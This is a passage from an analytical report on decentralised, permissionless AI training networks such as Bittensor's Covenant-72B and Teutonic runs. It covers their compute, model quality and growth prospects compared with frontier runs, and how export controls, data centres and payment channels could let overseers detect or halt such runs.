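*Covenant-72B* reports that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, based on ID numbers in Bittensor's ledger. It calls this a lower bound because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several IDs, so fewer than 70 separate people or companies may have contributed.

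BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections". They may well have been anonymous, but most of their machines were probably in data centres. Few people keep a server with eight B200s at home, since the GPUs alone can draw about eight kilowatts.

#### Size and duration

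The usual rule gives the training compute:

6 × 72 × 10^9 parameters × 1.1 × 10^12 text tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about eight times INTELLECT-1's total and one-twentieth of the EU's threshold. As with Templar's earlier run, the number of text tokens is an estimate, which Covenant AI based on the number of miners, the expected speed of their machines and the rate of failed uploads. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* gives a figure of roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, which would raise the compute to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

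At the reported pace, the whole run would have taken about 81 days. With an average of 16.9 participants, each step covered about 6.6 million text tokens, so 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 165,000 steps. (The previous section's estimate of 140,000 assumed that all 20 places were always full.) Each round had 30 steps and took about 21 minutes.

*Covenant-72B* reports that participants spent 94.5% of their time computing, because each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. This figure makes the run look more efficient than it was, because the 20 minutes were a fixed window and a server that finished early would have sat idle for the rest of it. During that window, each GPU did about 5.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, less than a quarter of a B200's peak. Part of the shortfall may come from the extra work of fitting such a large model into the memory of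 eight GPUs.

A centralized cluster running at 40% of peak speed could have done the same computation in 333,000 H100-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $670,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

#### What the blockchain did

The participants' GPUs did the training, and the updates travelled through Cloudflare, an ordinary cloud storage company. Bittensor's blockchain kept the list of participants, recorded where each one posted its updates, and paid them according to their Gauntlet scores. The blockchain helped Covenant AI attract and pay participants whose machines it would otherwise have had to rent.

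Covenant AI still made the main decisions about training. Its researchers reduced the size of the combined updates when progress slowed late in the run, and shortened the time miners had for each round when miners found ways to work faster. The company also chose the text, including a final 14 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and instructions, and it trained the chat version itself.

One large validator was responsible for the saved copy of the model that newcomers downloaded. Covenant AI reported that validators sometimes ran out of memory or failed in other ways, which could leave participants working from the wrong version.

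#### How good the model is

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2. It scored lower than both on tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2 70B and 82.9% for K2.

Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B matched its MMLU score with a little over half the compute. This doesn't mean that training over the internet is more efficient, because Covenant AI benefited from more than two years of progress in choosing training text, and the paper attributes the score differences mainly to data and training recipes. K2 is a fairer comparison because it is a similar size and used only slightly more compute. The results suggest that training over the internet did little harm to Covenant-72B's quality, at least with 20 participants.

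In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024, but called it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### From a trillion parameters to 8.6 billion

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Four days later Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's founder, restarted its training subnet under the name Teutonic. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), Steeves promised a model with 1 billion parameters in a week and one with 30 billion in a month, and said they would also train one with 1 trillion.

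BlockEden.xyz reported that the trillion-parameter run would take about four weeks and that it coincided with an American regulator's review of a proposed investment fund based on TAO. Training such a model on even the same amount of text as Covenant-72B would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or less if the model used only some of its parameters for each token. Doing the full amount in four weeks would require about 6,800 H100s at 40% of peak, more than 20 times the hardware used to train Covenant-72B.

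The subnet began with a model of 0.9 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* then announced a 24-billion-parameter model that would reuse the same layers several times. Teutonic-I, the model the subnet finished in August, has 8.6 billion parameters, although its developers market it as having 10 billion.

#### How the contest worked

Teutonic holds a contest in which one miner at a time improves the current best model, called the king, rather than combining updates from many participants. An earlier Bittensor subnet also used contests, producing models of up to 7 billion parameters that Macrocosmos said could outperform comparable models such as Falcon-7B.

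A miner downloads the king and trains it further, using any hardware, text and method, as long as the architecture stays the same. The miner then submits the new model as a challenger.

Next, the network picks passages of 2,048 text tokens from a pool of more than four trillion. The choice depends partly on a number from the blockchain that is fixed only when the miner submits the model, which makes it hard to prepare for particular passages. An evaluator runs both models on the same passages and measures the challenger's improvement on each:

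improvement = king's loss − challenger's loss

The challenger could come out ahead by luck, so the evaluator also estimates how much the average might vary. It draws a new sample from the list of improvements, allowing repeats, and averages it. It does this 10,000 times and finds the value that 99.9% of the averages exceed. The challenger wins only if that value is above 0.0015.

Suppose the evaluator uses 10,000 passages, as in the first contest, and a challenger lowers the loss by an average of 0.004. If the improvement typically varies by 0.05 between passages, the average has an uncertainty of 0.05 ÷ √10,000, or 0.0005. The cautious estimate is about 0.004 − 3.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00245, and the challenger becomes king. With an average improvement of 0.003, the estimate would be 0.00145 and the king would stay.

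By the rules that TAO Daily described in April, the king earned all of the subnet's new tokens until another model replaced it.

According to the model card for dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and held 2,163 duels. Challengers won 203 (9%). The developers picked the 191st winner as the best model, so the last twelve winners apparently lowered the loss in their own duels without improving the model overall.

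Checking a challenger in a duel over 10,000 passages takes only about half an hour on an H100 running at 40% of its peak. A copy of the king gains nothing, because its improvement over the king is zero.

But the contest avoids the problem of slow connections by having miners train separately. The model therefore has to fit on one miner's hardware, and miners can't share the work of a single improvement. The 1,960 losing challengers contributed nothing to the final model. Kings lasted only about eight hours on average, so a miner who trained for a week would probably have faced a much stronger king at the end.

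#### An unknown amount of compute

Nobody can say how many FLOP went into Teutonic-I, because miners chose their own hardware, text and training time and had to submit only the result. If every challenger trained for 8.3 hours, the average reign of a king, on eight B200s at the speed of Covenant-72B's participants, the total would be roughly 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP counting only the 203 winners, or 2.7 × 10^23 counting all 2,163 challengers.

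A regulator applying a compute threshold would have to decide whether to count the losing challengers' compute, then ask each miner what training it had done. The regulator would also need to know how the first king's training began, since the EU's threshold applies to cumulative compute.

Teutonic-I may well have begun with trained parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to Qwen's page for Qwen3.5-9B, that model has the same number of layers, width, vocabulary size and pattern of attention layers as Teutonic-I. Teutonic-I also uses a design called Quasar, and SILX AI's *Quasar-10B* explains that an earlier model with this design started from Qwen3.5's parameters. The makers of a chat version of Teutonic-I write that it continues Qwen3.5's "architecture lineage".

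Developers can copy a model's design and start with random parameters, so this evidence doesn't prove that the first king had Qwen's parameters. But the scores make a trained starting point more likely. Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, while INTELLECT-1, a slightly larger model trained on a trillion text tokens, scored 32.7%. In the example above, the winning challengers would have processed only about 500 billion tokens in total. Better training text could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

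If the first king came from Qwen, the contest improved a finished model, and most of the compute behind Teutonic-I came from Alibaba's data centres.

#### The dispute over Quasar-230K

A dispute on another Bittensor subnet shows how hard it can be to establish a model's history. In August 2026, SILX AI presented a model called Quasar-230K as the result of 230,000 training steps. *Quasar-230k*, a preserved copy with an analysis attached, says that the model is Ling, another company's open model, with its values rearranged and many of their signs flipped. After undoing these changes, the analysts found that about 95% of the values in the model's main layers were identical to Ling's.

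SILX AI's *Quasar-230K* confirms that the model started from Ling and that an early experiment rearranged Ling's parameters without changing what the model did. SILX AI says it later changed parts of the model substantially, so the two sides still disagree about how much training SILX AI did. SILX AI also concedes that inspecting a model's parameters cannot show how many training steps or text tokens went into it.

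In this case someone recognised the original model. A developer could use the same trick to hide training as well as to fake it, for example by presenting a heavily trained model as a light revision of somebody else's.

### Since August 2026

Teutonic-I appears to be the latest large model that an open network has finished. Its planned successor has 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active for each text token. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting version with random parameters, so all of the finished model's training will have come from the contest. That would make it a much better test than Teutonic-I. The contest will also be harder to enter, because each miner has to train the whole model alone. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes about 1.8 terabytes of memory, more than eight B200 GPUs have.

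According to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*, Chutes, the Bittensor subnet that runs AI models for customers, has demonstrated training on a 176-billion-parameter model using four machines linked by the internet. This shows that the software can handle a model of that size, but four machines would take a very long time to pre-train one.

### How the models compare

The table covers models that groups pre-trained over the internet, and Llama 2 70B for comparison. It leaves out INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3, which were reinforcement-learning runs.

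| Model | Parameters | Text tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could take part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants with eight H100s each | MMLU 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | MMLU 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | about 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s or the equivalent | MMLU 67.1% |
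| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone whom Pluralis's gatekeeper admitted, mostly with consumer GPUs | Loss close to a centralised run |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | no record | no record | Anyone, with any hardware that could train the model | MMLU 75.3% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta only | MMLU 65.6% |

These models are well behind the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. CortexLM's *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview* reports a score of 73.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has an eighth as many parameters. The test conditions differed, and Qwen's model could reason at length before answering, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points.

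CortexLM's chat version of Teutonic-I scored 69.8%, slightly below Qwen3.5-9B, the model it may descend from, on the same test. It did better than Qwen on mathematics and programming. CortexLM first reported Qwen's score as about 21% because its test cut Qwen off before it had finished reasoning.

Qwen3.5-9B is itself no longer near the top. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this newer model came within a point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Someone who just wants a capable model to download has little reason to choose one from an open training network.

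## How far open networks are from frontier scale

Akash had an average of 334 GPUs on offer in early 2026. Suppose that all of them were H100s and that they worked together on one model at 40% of their peak speed. They would need about 2.4 years to reach the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP:

334 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.32 × 10^17 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (1.32 × 10^17) ≈ 7.6 × 10^7 seconds, or 2.4 years

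The 84 GPUs in use would need about 9.5 years. California's threshold of 1e26 would take ten times as long in each case.

The 2.4-year estimate is optimistic. Many of the GPUs were slower than H100s, and they belonged to dozens of owners, whereas the assumed 40% utilisation is what a well-run data centre achieves. The developer would also have to outbid every other customer on Akash for that whole time.

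Few developers would start such a long run, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Epoch AI has used this idea to estimate the longest run that makes sense. In a simple version, a developer has a fixed finishing date and keeps the chips and methods it starts with. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the best length for the run is 1 ÷ ln(g) years. If g is 2, that is about 17 months. A run of 2.4 years would make sense only if progress were no faster than about 50% a year.

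### The largest open run and the largest models

Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, was the largest open training run documented by March 2026. It used about 1/20 of the EU's compute threshold and 1/200 of California's.

A single donor has since funded a larger training run. In September 2026 the open-science project Marin began training a model on GPU time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model uses 23 billion parameters for each text token, and Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. This would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total. About 800 H100s at 40% of peak could complete the run in the three months allowed.

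The compute used to train frontier models is harder to estimate, because most companies keep it secret. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels the figure speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had been overestimating the size of the company's training runs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and that some took much less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

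The word "most" means the biggest models may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next large model. Nesov is an outsider and had to revise earlier guesses after the disclosure.

| Run or threshold | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model (planned) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 |
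| EU threshold | 10^25 | 21 |
| California's threshold, and upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 210 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 600 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3,100 |

Some of the best models of 2026 were therefore trained with at most about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, a smaller gap than most people had assumed. The gap in capability is wider than this ratio suggests. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and even an open network that gathered 1e26 FLOP would lack Anthropic's unpublished methods.

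Epoch AI dates the first model above 1e26 FLOP to February 2025 and extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Given the disclosure, that forecast is probably too high if other companies' training runs resemble Anthropic's.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the largest active network, was training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. It put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, a frontier data centre, at 3 × 10^20, or about 300 times faster.

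Epoch AI's figure for Templar's speed looks more than ten times too high. Covenant-72B's participants did about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in each 21-minute round, or 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second. The run combined work from at most 20 participants, most of them with eight B200s, and even at their peak 160 B200s can do only about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP a second. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's estimate, based on Folding@home, that such networks could grow at least thirtyfold. Folding@home's peak of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second was more than thirty times the lower figure, but less than three times Epoch AI's figure for Templar.

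With the lower figure, the data centre was more than 4,000 times faster. That gap roughly halves if the data centre trains with 16-bit numbers, as most open runs have, because Epoch AI assumed faster 8-bit training.

#### The arithmetic of catching up

Epoch AI also looked at finished runs. The largest ones over the internet, including those with approved participants, had used roughly 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. They had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

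years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(open growth ÷ frontier growth)

For a 1,000-fold gap, this gives ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4), or 5.0 years. Epoch AI's figure is 5.5 years, which would mean mid-2031.

| Gap | Growth of open runs per year | Growth of frontier runs per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | 20-fold | 5-fold | 3.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 |
| 3,000-fold | 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.8 |
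| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold | never |

The size of the gap has little effect on how long open networks would take to reach frontier scale. Tripling it adds less than ten months, whereas halving the growth rate of open runs doubles the time.

That growth rate is the weakest part of the forecast. A series that grew 600,000-fold to reach a few times 10^23 FLOP must have started at around 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under an hour. A few friends with servers could go from one GPU to a hundred, but the next thousandfold increase would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

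#### Two possible ceilings

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to stop this growth. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit updates. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would cut the data eightfold and allow a model eight times as large. Developers would usually train such a model on eight times as much text, so the run could use 64 times as much compute. Exchanging data without pausing training could allow another fourfold increase, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in all. Nobody has combined these methods at that scale.

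Epoch AI's doubts are about getting hold of the hardware, and it uses two older networks to judge how much an open network might gather. The first is Folding@home. If its volunteers' machines had trained a model at their peak speed for 100 days, they would have done:

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is twice the EU's threshold and about the scale of GPT-4, but only 1/25 the scale of Grok 4. It is a generous estimate for training, because protein simulations split into pieces that machines can work on independently.

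The second is Bitcoin, whose rewards have drawn in far more equipment than volunteering did. Using a filing by the mining company IREN, Epoch AI put the cost of building mining capacity at about $30 million for each billion billion guesses a second. The whole network makes about 943 times as many guesses, so it would cost roughly $30 billion to build. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which Epoch AI says could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's own machines can't train models, because their chips are built only for mining. The comparison shows how much investment a token can attract, though Bitcoin is the most successful token so far.

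Even that would not be enough to catch up if present trends continue. If the largest frontier run grows fivefold a year for five more years, it will use about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 500 times the Bitcoin ceiling. Completing that run in 100 days would take around 450 million H100s at 40% of peak, nearly 30 times the world's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that open runs could grow 50-fold before reaching the Folding@home ceiling and 5,000-fold before reaching the Bitcoin ceiling, and that this growth could last another three to six years. But the runs are growing 20-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach the ceilings in 1.3 and 2.8 years. The longer estimate seems to come from using fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap with the frontier is closing. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that open runs will not catch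 up this decade, because they would reach the ceilings sooner.

The companies with the most chips also have little reason to join an open network. They can build data centres that train more efficiently, and link several if one site can't get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and the run could reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

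### What happened in 2026

If the compute used in the largest open run had kept growing 20-fold a year from March 2026, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December. No documented run has come close. Teutonic's promised trillion-parameter model could have exceeded that figure, at up to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the subnet finished a far smaller model. Growth had already slowed before that, as Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience.

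Nine months without a record is by itself only weak evidence that the trend has ended, because large runs have been so few that one ambitious project could restore it. But at least one of the groups best able to attempt such a project has turned to other goals. Nous Research, which trained Consilience, announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would train several models in parallel, "moving from provability to performance".

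Pluralis-8B, the best-documented run since March, was also slower than Covenant-72B. Avraham and colleagues measured its total compute at 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's. Its machines ran at 24% of their combined peak, or roughly 10^16 operations a second, a seventh of Covenant-72B's speed. Pluralis allowed only consumer GPUs and one modest data-centre model, the L40S, to show that training did not depend on powerful data-centre chips.

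The run did show that people wanted to take part. Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, and the run reached that limit within two days. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of them never got in. The rest typically waited about six hours.

The queue still represented little computing power. Pluralis supplied all the machines for the first and last groups of layers, which made up 30% of the pool's capacity, and about a quarter of the machines for the groups in between, so it probably provided around half of the computing power. The 60 outsiders contributed about as much as 20 H100s. If all 612 addresses had joined at once with similar machines, they would have matched about 200 H100s.

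Frontier hardware grew much faster. In December 2025 Epoch AI put Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By September 2026 it put the site at 700,000, with a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a cost of $35 billion. By November SpaceX's Colossus 2 had replaced it as the largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped enough of Google's AI chips to match the computing power of 2 million H100s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

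The hardware gap has therefore widened. The gap between training runs may not have, because Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September. Either companies are using most of their new chips for other work, or they are keeping larger runs secret.

The legal thresholds don't move with the frontier, so an open run could reach them much sooner than it could reach the frontier. If the largest open run grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, it would pass 1e25 FLOP in March 2027 and 1e26 around the end of 2027. At fivefold a year, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. If it only doubled each year, it wouldn't pass even 1e25 until 2030.

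### What it would take to attract the chips

The world has enough chips for a very large open run. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five large technology companies owned about 71% of them, and others owned the remaining 4.6 million or so. A 100-day run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 1% of that remainder. Even if training with thousands of participants took six times as much compute, the run would need only about 4% of it.

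Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply of AI chips at the end of 2025. But other customers may already be using the rest. Pearl's token rewards brought much of the spare capacity on Vast.ai into use within months. Once the idle GPUs are taken, a network has to bid for ones that already have paying customers.

Token rewards can quickly become more valuable when a network does well. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that TAO rose from $180 to more than $332 as news of Covenant-72B spread, and that the market valued Templar's subnet at over $550 million. Because Bittensor creates a fixed number of tokens, this rise nearly doubles the dollar value of miners' rewards, which attracts more hardware. A fall has the opposite effect, and TAO dropped sharply when Covenant AI left a month later.

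#### The price of a useful operation

At $2 an hour and 40% of peak, a run of 1e25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million and one of 1e26 costs $140 million. An open run costs more, because it wastes more of the hardware. Covenant-72B's GPUs averaged about 22% of their peak, counting the pauses between rounds. The network also used only 16.9 of the 24.4 contributions it received in an average round. By Epoch AI's formula, splitting the training among 20 participants also takes 1.8 times as much compute to get an equally good model. Together:

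cost of open run ÷ cost of central run ≈ (40 ÷ 22) × (24.4 ÷ 16.9) × 1.8 ≈ 4.7

This estimate assumes that every participant, including those whose work the network rejects, has to earn the normal rent for a GPU. The last factor may be too high, since Covenant-72B scored about as well as K2, a similar model trained on an ordinary cluster. Without that factor, the ratio is 2.6.

Older GPUs rent for less per hour but are a more expensive way to train a large model. Akash's subsidy programme budgeted $0.82 an hour for an A100 and $1.50 for an H100, but matching one H100 takes about three A100s, which would cost nearly $2.50 an hour at those rates. The older GPUs still make sense for small jobs that don't need a whole H100.

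Bittensor is the network best able to afford a large run. At TAO's price in May 2026, new tokens for miners on all its subnets were worth about $150 million a year. If an open run costs 4.7 times as much as a centralized one, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $65 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $650 million. Bittensor could afford the smaller run if token holders backed one project heavily enough. The larger run would take more than four years of all miners' pay, including those whose work is unrelated to training. If runs grew 20-fold a year for two years from Covenant-72B, they would reach about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost over $1.2 billion at today's prices.

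Growth of 20-fold a year therefore looks unlikely to last unless customers start paying. *Unextractable Protocol Models* argues that large collaborations are not economically feasible until contributors can recover their costs. It proposes splitting a model so that no participant ever holds all of it, which would let the contributors charge for its use. By contrast, anyone can download Covenant-72B for free. A network that sold access would have to compete with companies that train more cheaply, and with free models that are already better than anything an open network has produced.

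Better algorithms are the strongest reason to expect more from open networks than these calculations suggest. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive, so a model as good as Fable 5.0 might now take 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Once such methods are public, open networks can use them to match any given model with less compute. But the leading companies usually have them first and can apply them to far more chips.

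## What overseers can still see and stop

An overseer can find or stop a training run only through the people and companies it relies on. Who they are depends mostly on who owns the chips. Policy writers use "decentralised training" for at least four arrangements, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who directs the training |
|---|---|---|
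| Renting from an open marketplace | Many providers | One customer |
| Pooled permissionless training | Many participants | A coordinator, or the network's rules |
| One developer scattering its own hardware | The developer | The developer |
| A large company linking its own data centres | The company | The company |

The record of Akash, Bittensor and the other networks is evidence about the first two. It has little bearing on the third, because a developer that owns all its machines has no strangers to recruit, pay or check. Only the methods for training over slow connections apply to it. The record has almost no bearing on the fourth, where a regulator knows which company to question about a run. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models that companies trained across several data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*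 quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites.

Pooled runs have also had somebody in charge. Kryś and colleagues say a network can remain centralised in two ways. All the updates may pass through one server, or one organisation may assign each machine's work and check that it gets done. They found no training protocol in 2025 that had eliminated both. Covenant-72B's participants downloaded each other's updates, but Covenant AI still ran the project. Pluralis admitted the contributors to Pluralis-8B's training and averaged the parameters on its own machines.

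### Chip sales and the US remote-access rule

American export controls apply when an advanced chip is sold abroad or changes hands there, but until recently they did not apply to renting one. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs these controls, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a licence could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

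A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed:

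TPP of a chip = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per number

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak, that many chips would need a little over a year to do 1e25 FLOP.

Today's open networks are below this threshold. If all 334 GPUs on Akash in early 2026 had been H100s, in one building and rented to one Chinese company, they would have reached less than half of it. The servers training Covenant-72B at any one time, equivalent to about 300 H100s, would have reached about 40%. The rule matters more to the data centres that list spare machines on these networks, since they may have far more chips and may also serve other customers.

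The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". It is unclear whether that includes a pooled training run. Covenant-72B's participants all held copies of the same model and exchanged updates about every 21 minutes, which sounds like replication, but they were competing for rewards and had no common operator. The way the rule adds up separate sites may change, since Morrison Foerster single it out as something companies should comment on before 19 January 2027.

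The other difficulty is establishing what a provider knows about its customer. A provider on Akash sees a customer's wallet address, which doesn't show where the customer is headquartered. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask, so a data centre can't protect itself by not asking. But it is hard to say what a provider should conclude from an anonymous request for eight GPUs. In a pooled run, it isn't clear who the customer is. The participants supply computing power in return for tokens, and the closest thing to a customer is the company that coordinates the run. If that company were Chinese, the rule might apply, but nobody has tested this.

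Other export rules come closer to requiring exporters to identify who will use the chips. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters making some sales of H200s to China must also describe how the buyer will identify its own customers and list the remote users it expects in China and certain other countries. An owner who rents chips to anonymous wallets could hardly supply such a list.

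These controls work best before the chips reach their owners. A data centre that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the rule covers later changes in how a chip is used. But a licensing office has no practical way to control a gaming card in someone's home, and Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on such cards. Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to matter, because the new training methods reduce the need for fast connections but not the need for chips. They suggest that future controls could also cover memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a server.

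### The data centres that host providers

Most of the servers that trained Covenant-72B were probably in commercial buildings. The operator of a commercial building has a contract with the server's owner or renter, keeps payment records, meters the electricity and can turn off the power.

A data centre usually cannot tell what its servers are calculating, and current AI law gives it little reason to find out, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both put their duties on the developer of a model. Rules that would make data centres check their customers have made less progress. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, contained such a requirement, but the governor vetoed it, as AI policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. In autumn 2024, Ball expected the US Commerce Department to finalise a similar federal rule. In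 July 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads was still moving too slowly.

One concern is that a customer could divide a large run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. This is called "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. The companies might detect it from how much data a group of machines sends and which internet addresses receive it. But each company sees only its own part, so they would have to compare their data.

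Covenant-72B shows both halves of this problem, although nobody was hiding the training run. Each server sent about 2 gigabytes and received roughly 30 in every round, for nearly three months. Any one host could have seen this pattern without learning that a couple of dozen similar machines existed elsewhere. But all the updates went through Cloudflare, which could have seen the whole group and closed the accounts. The participants could presumably have moved to another storage company, with some delay.

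### Network companies and payments

The companies behind the networks are easier to find than the providers. io.net can block any machine. Overclock Labs manages the wallets of Akash customers who pay by card, and those customers account for most of the spending on Akash's main website. The Opentensor Foundation has halted Bittensor's blockchain once. None of these organisations has duties under the AI Act or SB 53 merely for running a network, but each has an address where a court can send an order.

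An order to one of them might not end the activity. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Bittensor's founder restarted its training subnet four days later. This is the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when a pooled project loses its coordinator. But the subnet began again with a model of 0.9 billion parameters, and it has not published a run known to match Covenant-72B in computing power. A regulator might count this as success, since the scale of the training mattered more than the subnet's survival.

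Miners also need to sell their tokens to pay for electricity or rent. Exchanges that deal in ordinary money generally have to identify their customers, so they can connect some addresses with names. If large exchanges stopped trading TAO, miners would find it harder to sell, and its price would probably fall, reducing the value of their rewards. That would hurt every subnet, including those unrelated to training.

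The US has just decided against one extension of these checks. According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, the Treasury's financial-crime agency withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller international payments and to include cryptocurrency. Existing rules for exchanges remain, but overseers will have less information for tracing a network's foreign participants through their payments than the proposal would have provided.

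### What a public run reveals

A pooled run that pays strangers has to advertise, because participants must hear about it and, if it pays in tokens, buyers must believe in it. Covenant-72B's entry requirements were public, and Bittensor's ledger listed its participants by ID number and recorded where each posted its updates. An official who wanted to know more could have registered as a participant.

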